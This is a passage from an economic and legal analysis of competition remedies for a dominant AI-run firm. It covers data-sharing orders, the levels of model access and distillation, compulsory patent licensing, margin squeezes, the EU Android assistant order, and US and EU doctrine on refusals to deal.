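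Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, studied these policies in many countries and found that investment in new financial technology companies rose after governments adopted them. Countries with a promising financial technology industry may have been more likely to adopt the policies, so the policies may not explain all of the rise. The evidence on individual customers in Britain is more direct. Open banking helped consumers there get financial advice and credit, and small businesses that used it formed relationships with new lenders.

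*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) shows that sharing can nevertheless leave borrowers worse off, even when each is free to refuse. To see one reason, suppose there are three equal-sized groups of borrowers, with default risks of 2, 6 and 10 per cent. If nobody shares, a lender has to charge everyone for the average risk of 6 per cent. The safest group then shares its records to get a better price, which raises the average among the rest to 8 per cent. The middle group now shares too, to avoid paying for 8. It ends up paying for 6, as it did at the start, but has given up its privacy. The riskiest group now pays for 10 whether or not it shares. More competition between lenders could lower everyone's price and make up for these losses, but the freedom to refuse protects borrowers less than it seems to when lenders treat refusal as a sign of high risk.

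### Sharing the example firm's data

Each of the example firm's rivals would need different records, and often from a division that it doesn't compete with.

| Rival | Most useful records | How to supply them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Sales by product, region and day | In bulk, without customers' details | Rivals may copy the shop's choice of products |
| Delivery company | Travel times and failed deliveries | In bulk, by street instead of by house | A quiet street may have few customers |
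| Lender | An applicant's purchases | With her consent, one person at a time | Many people won't consent |
| Assistant | Requests, and what users did next | In bulk after heavy filtering | Conversations are long and revealing |

The lender is the hardest case and the most important, because pooling data accounts for most of its lead. In the earlier example, its model catches 80 of every 100 defaulters, and its nearest rival's catches 68. A breakup would reduce the gap from 12 to 2 by bringing the lender down to 70. Data-sharing could reduce the gap just as much by improving the rival's model. If the rival gained as much from the other divisions' records as the lender does, it would catch 78, and borrowers could choose between two lenders that are both more accurate than either would be after a breakup.

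The catch is coverage. If a share c of the rival's applicants let it see their records, and it learns as much from each as the example firm does, the remaining gap is

12 − 10c

At 30 per cent it is still 9 points. The rival would also have less data to learn from. To learn which purchases predict default, it needs to see both the purchases and the repayments of past borrowers. If it has 200,000 past borrowers, 30 per cent of them consent and 3 per cent of those defaulted, it would have 1,800 defaults to study. A firm with two million borrowers and the same default rate would have 60,000. Anonymised bulk data can't fill this gap, because it doesn't link purchases to loans.

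An independent body could fill some of this gap. The shop and all the competing lenders would send it records under coded identities. The body would match the records and let each lender train a model on them on the body's own computers, without taking any records out. Every lender could then learn from all the matched defaults, and would need an applicant's consent only to look up her purchases when she applied. The arrangement would need a clear legal basis, since the earlier borrowers never agreed to it. It would also put very sensitive records in one place, so the body's security would have to be at least as good as a large bank's.

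The order should define the data by what the firm uses, as the European parity rule does, instead of listing fields. A largely AI-run firm could change what it records, and how, within days. If the order listed fields, the shared model might soon depend on fields that rivals never see. The enforcer would need a running log of which records go into the model's training and decisions, and an auditor who can compare that log with what rivals receive.

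## Ordering the firm to open its models

A rival that receives the example firm's data still has to train a model on it, and may lack the computing power or engineers to do so. A model-access remedy would let the rival use what the shared model has already learned. Access can range from paying for individual answers to learning how the firm trains its models.

| Level of access | What a rival gains | What it still lacks | How the firm could frustrate it |
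|---|---|---|---|
| Paid use of outputs | Answers as good as the firm's own, from the first day | Any control over the model | High fees, slow responses, or an older version for outsiders |
| Fine-tuning | A version adapted to its own records | A copy it can take elsewhere | Withdrawing the version that the rival has adapted |
| Permission to distil | A model of its own with selected skills | The rest of the model's abilities, and new ones as they appear | Limits on queries, or answers with the useful detail removed |
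| Licence to the weights | A full copy that it can run and change | New versions, and the means to make them | Late delivery, or leaving out the software around the model |
| Disclosure of training methods | The knowledge to build similar models | Data and computing power | Incomplete or outdated documents |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on the rival's own records. The adapted model usually stays on the owner's computers, so a rival that stops paying loses access to it.

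A higher level of access isn't always more useful. Suppose a rival lender pays the firm for predictions, and the firm looks up each applicant's purchases, with her consent, before making one. The rival could then catch the same 80 of every 100 defaulters as the firm's own lender. If the rival received the weights instead, it would have a model trained to predict default from purchases, but no purchase data to feed into it.

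### Paying for the leader's answers

The closest evidence on paid use of outputs is the experiment in which a Chinese company withheld the market leader's search suggestions from some of its own users. Lei and colleagues explain that the company paid the leader for each query and ranked the leader's suggestions together with its own. Both groups had the same ranking software and screen, so they differed only in whether the leader's suggestions were available.

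Users who lost the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less and pressed the ordinary search button 5.7 per cent more often, but they didn't search less. Access to the leader's suggestions therefore made the product somewhat better without changing how much people used it, at least over 16 weeks. Heavy users reacted most to losing them, so access may help a small rival keep its heavy users more than it helps it win new ones.

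The experiment also gives some support to the objection that access turns rivals into dependent customers. The loss, which shrank over the 16 weeks, was about 1.7 percentage points for searches new to a user but only 0.3 points for repeated searches. Lei and colleagues suggest that relying on the leader had slowed the company's learning. The company received the leader's answers but not the data behind them, so clicks on those answers did little to train its own software.

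A rival can reduce this dependence by using the leader's answers only where its own are weak. In a one-day test on about 250,000 users, the company moved the leader's suggestions down the list instead of removing them. The researchers think this could keep some of the benefit while still letting the company learn. An enforcer can also set an end date, though a rival smaller than this company would need longer to catch up.

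The American search judgment does set an end date. Besides sharing data, Google has to let qualified competitors show its search results and text adverts to their own users, an arrangement called syndication. Judge Mehta's December 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes syndication as a bridge for rivals still building their own search engines. The terms address several ways Google could make access useless.

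| What Google might do | Term in the judgment |
|---|---|
| Charge rivals more | Prices no worse than any other customer pays |
| Make rivals' pages look like Google's | Display rules no stricter than in its most permissive existing licence |
| Drag out negotiations | Five years from the day a rival signs, even if the six-year judgment ends first |
| Give rivals slow or unreliable adverts | Performance equivalent to what other customers ordinarily get |
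| Cut off a rival's adverts over an alleged breach | Notice to the enforcers, and a pause if they go to court |

The judgment lets rivals buy Google's search results but bars them from reselling the results or training language models on them. Mehta had set the price of the data at marginal cost, but he refused to do the same for search results because such a low price would discourage other companies from supplying them. He thought five years was long enough because potential competitors had said so. The browser company Brave had moved entirely to its own index in about two years.

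One term could work against the rivals by letting Google use what it learns from supplying them with adverts to improve its own advertising systems. A similar term would do more harm in an order against the example firm, because a rival lender's queries would show the firm which borrowers the rival was trying to win. The order should stop the firm from using those queries for anything except answering them.

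### How much distillation transfers

A rival can gain more from a model's outputs if it is allowed to train on them. The dispute over Chinese distillation of American models, which means training on their outputs, gives some idea of how much more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use.

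Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters. That is very little data for a model of this size. A former Alibaba engineer says part of the appeal of training on another model's answers is that a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

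Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model. But according to Reuters, it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

Nobody has established how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither offered a comparison of similar models trained with and without outputs from American models.

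The dispute suggests an upper limit on how much distillation can help. Even with distillation and everything else combined, the best Chinese open-weight model was still about three months behind in early December 2026. The dispute also suggests that a court order permitting distillation would mostly help rivals that now obey the terms of use.

Distillation could help the example firm's rivals more in a narrow task, such as predicting loan defaults, than in general ability. When a past borrower repays, a lender learns only that she did not default. If the shared model puts her risk at 7 per cent, the rival also gets an estimate of how likely she was to default. A rival with few past defaults to study could therefore learn a lot from the model's predictions about the rival's own borrowers. The firm could prevent this by providing only "accept" or "decline" answers, so the order should specify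 the form of the answers. Rivals would also copy the model's mistakes, so a borrower whom the shared model wrongly rejected might be rejected by every lender.

### Why a patent licence lasts longer

Governments have opened firms' technology before, mostly by making them license patents. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable fee. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) counted how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's free patents, compared with similar patents the settlement didn't cover. Citations rose by about 17 per cent in the first five years, mostly because young and small companies cited the free patents more.

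But they found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the case was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a rival manufacturer with free patents had few customers to sell to. After the 1984 breakup ended that arrangement, patenting in Bell's fields rose. The two decrees came nearly three decades apart and much else changed in between, but together they suggest that a licence helps rivals least where the owner controls access to customers. A copy of the shared model might do more for a start-up in insurance than for a rival shop, which would still need the example firm's assistant to send it customers.

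*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) found a similar benefit in chemicals. The US government seized German-owned patents during the First World War and then licensed many of them to American companies. American inventors then patented about 20 per cent more in the affected fields, but the increase took several years to appear.

A firm that licenses a patent can benefit even if it is slow to learn how to use the invention. American patents lasted 17 years then, and an invention works as well in the last year as in the first. A copy of a model is worth paying for only while it is better than what a rival can get elsewhere. Recently, a model's lead in general ability has lasted a few months, until somebody released an open-weight model that was just as good. What the model has learned about customers may stay useful for longer, but it also goes out of date.

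Suppose a patent licence and a model licence are each initially worth £100 million a year. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the patent licence is worth about £900 million over 17 years. If the model's value halves every four months, its licence is worth less than £50 million in total. If a rival needed a year to learn how to use the model, the licence would by then have lost seven-eighths of its yearly value.

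An ageing copy of the firm's model can still be a good starting point for a rival. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Training methods should stay useful for longer than weights, because a rival can apply a good method to its next model. But a court would struggle to tell whether the firm had disclosed everything. Microsoft's protocol documents still had hundreds of open issues when the court's oversight of them ended.

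Lasting access therefore requires new versions, but ordering the firm to share those could also do the most damage to investment. Suppose a new version costs £300 million to train, adds £250 million to the value of the firm's own products, and wins £100 million of business from rivals that don't have it. If rivals get it free on the first day, the firm won't gain that £100 million, so it won't train the new version. If rivals instead pay more than £50 million in licence fees, it will.

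The 1956 decree dealt with this by treating old and new patents differently. An enforcer could similarly let the firm charge only the cost of copying for existing versions, and add a share of the training cost to the price of later ones. The loss of incentive may also be smaller than it looks. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that German inventors patented more in fields where the United States had licensed German patents, possibly because they faced more competition.

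### A fee that leaves no profit

The firm can obey an order to sell access and still make it worthless. If p is what a lender earns from a loan, a is the access fee and c is its other costs, including defaults, a rival's profit on the loan is

p − a − c

Suppose the example firm's lender and its rival are equally efficient, and running the model costs the firm £2 per loan.

| Situation | Loan price | Access fee | Rival's other costs | Rival's profit | Firm's profit on its own loans |
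|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable terms | £100 | £20 | £70 | £10 | £28 |
| The firm raises the fee | £100 | £35 | £70 | −£5 | £28 |
| The firm cuts its loan price, and the rival has to match it | £85 | £20 | £70 | −£5 | £13 |
| The firm gives the rival an older version, which misses more defaulters | £100 | £20 | £82 | −£2 | £28 |

Economists call this a margin squeeze. The firm makes money in every row because the fee its own lender pays stays within the firm. Capping the fee at £20 would prevent the outcome in the second row, but not those in the third and fourth.

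A better check is whether the firm's own lender would make a profit if it actually paid the fee. It would lose £5 per loan in the second and third rows, which exposes the squeeze. But it would seem to earn £10 per loan in the fourth row, because it uses the newer version of the model and has fewer defaults. The order must therefore also give outsiders the same version at the same time, and an auditor should check compliance by sending identical applications through both routes.

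Even a fee that passes the check may do little for borrowers. At a £30 fee, an equally efficient rival breaks even charging £100 and would lose money charging less. A fee based on cost would let the rival charge less, but would give the firm less reason to improve the model. Mehta could tie Google's price to what its other customers pay. But the example firm may have no other customers for its credit predictions, so under FRAND terms the enforcer would have to work out a reasonable price from the firm's costs.

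### Opening the platform instead of the model

A rival assistant may have an excellent model of its own and still lose because users can't wake it by voice and it can't act in their apps. It needs access to the platform, which is a different remedy from access to a model. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals this access to Android. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices, where many of the functions an assistant needs were almost exclusive to Google's Gemini.

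The order covers 11 functions. Users will be able to call a rival assistant with a spoken phrase or the home button. With their consent, the assistant will be able to read the screen, work in the background and carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering the items on a shopping list. Google has to provide these functions free, make them work as well for rivals as for its own services, and give rivals any additions at the same time as its own services get them. It can't reserve the functions for the phone's default assistant.

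Only one of the 11 functions opens Google's own models. It covers those built into Android, including Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone. Google already let other developers use Gemini Nano, but now has to make it perform as well for them as for its own services. Another function lets rivals run their own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's. The list doesn't include the larger Gemini models that run in data centres, so a rival that wants something as capable has to build or buy it.

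*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the April draft of the order well targeted and said it could strengthen incentives to innovate. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* argues that the final version gave Google back some of the control that the draft had taken away. Nobody can yet measure the effect on competition, because Google has until August 2027 to open most of the functions and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once. Google has appealed the order, arguing that it weakens privacy and creates security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

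The example firm's rivals would need different kinds of access. A rival lender would mainly need the shared model's predictions, while a rival shop would need the assistant to search its products, compare its prices and place orders. But the assistant could do all of this and still recommend the firm's own shop more often, and neither kind of access would remove the firm's reason to favor it.

### Misuse as a risk and as an excuse

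Opening a model also makes misuse harder to prevent. A firm that sells only outputs can watch for dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, they can weaken its safeguards, but the firm can still inspect the training records and test the result. Once a rival runs the weights on its own computers, the firm can't see how the rival uses them. But if the firm may refuse access on safety grounds, it has an obvious excuse to refuse its competitors.

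The Android order tries to address both problems. For five sensitive functions, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps, Google may admit only developers that meet privacy and security standards. The standards must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Independent bodies will certify developers alongside Google, and each decision must come within four weeks.

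Similar rules could work for the example firm's credit predictions. Four weeks may be too short for access to a powerful general model, since testers would have to look for dangerous uses that nobody has thought of. If a model has such uses, the order should not require the firm to share the model's weights. A rival lender could instead get a small distilled credit model, like the one a spun-off lender might take with it.

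### Whether a court can order access

In the United States, a firm can usually choose whom it deals with. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1985, when it held a ski company liable for ending a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival, but *Trinko* later described that case as near the limit of liability. If the example firm has never licensed its shared model, it has no such arrangement to end. Charging a fee that squeezes rivals wouldn't make it liable either. In *linkLine* (2009), the court held that a firm with no duty to supply its rivals has no duty to leave them a profit, provided its own retail price isn't predatory.

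Judges have more freedom once they have found another violation, so Mehta resolved his remaining doubts about the terms in the enforcers' favour. He still had to heed *Trinko*'s warning against duties that a court can't supervise. He borrowed prices and conditions from Google's existing licences and left much of the supervision to a technical committee. The parties promised to bring him only their most important disputes, but he wrote that he was sceptical. A judge dealing with the example firm might have no licences to borrow from, and would have to supervise a product that changes faster.

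European law is more open to requiring access, but the test depends on how the firm has used its asset. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 ruling, a dominant firm that built something for its own business has to share it only if rivals cannot do without it and other strict conditions are met. In February 2025, the Court of Justice set an easier test in a case involving Google, which had refused to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use as well. A firm in Google's position may charge a fair fee and take a reasonable time to make the connection. It may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible.

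The easier test would probably apply to the example firm's assistant if outside shops could already sell through it, while the *Bronner* test would apply to the shared model if only the firm's own divisions used it. It is unclear how courts would treat a model the firm had sold to some outsiders, but the distinction gives a dominant firm a reason not to sell access to anyone. The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem for Android because Google's duty depends on what its own services can use, even if it has never opened those functions to others. A law requiring access to the example firm's model would need a similar rule.
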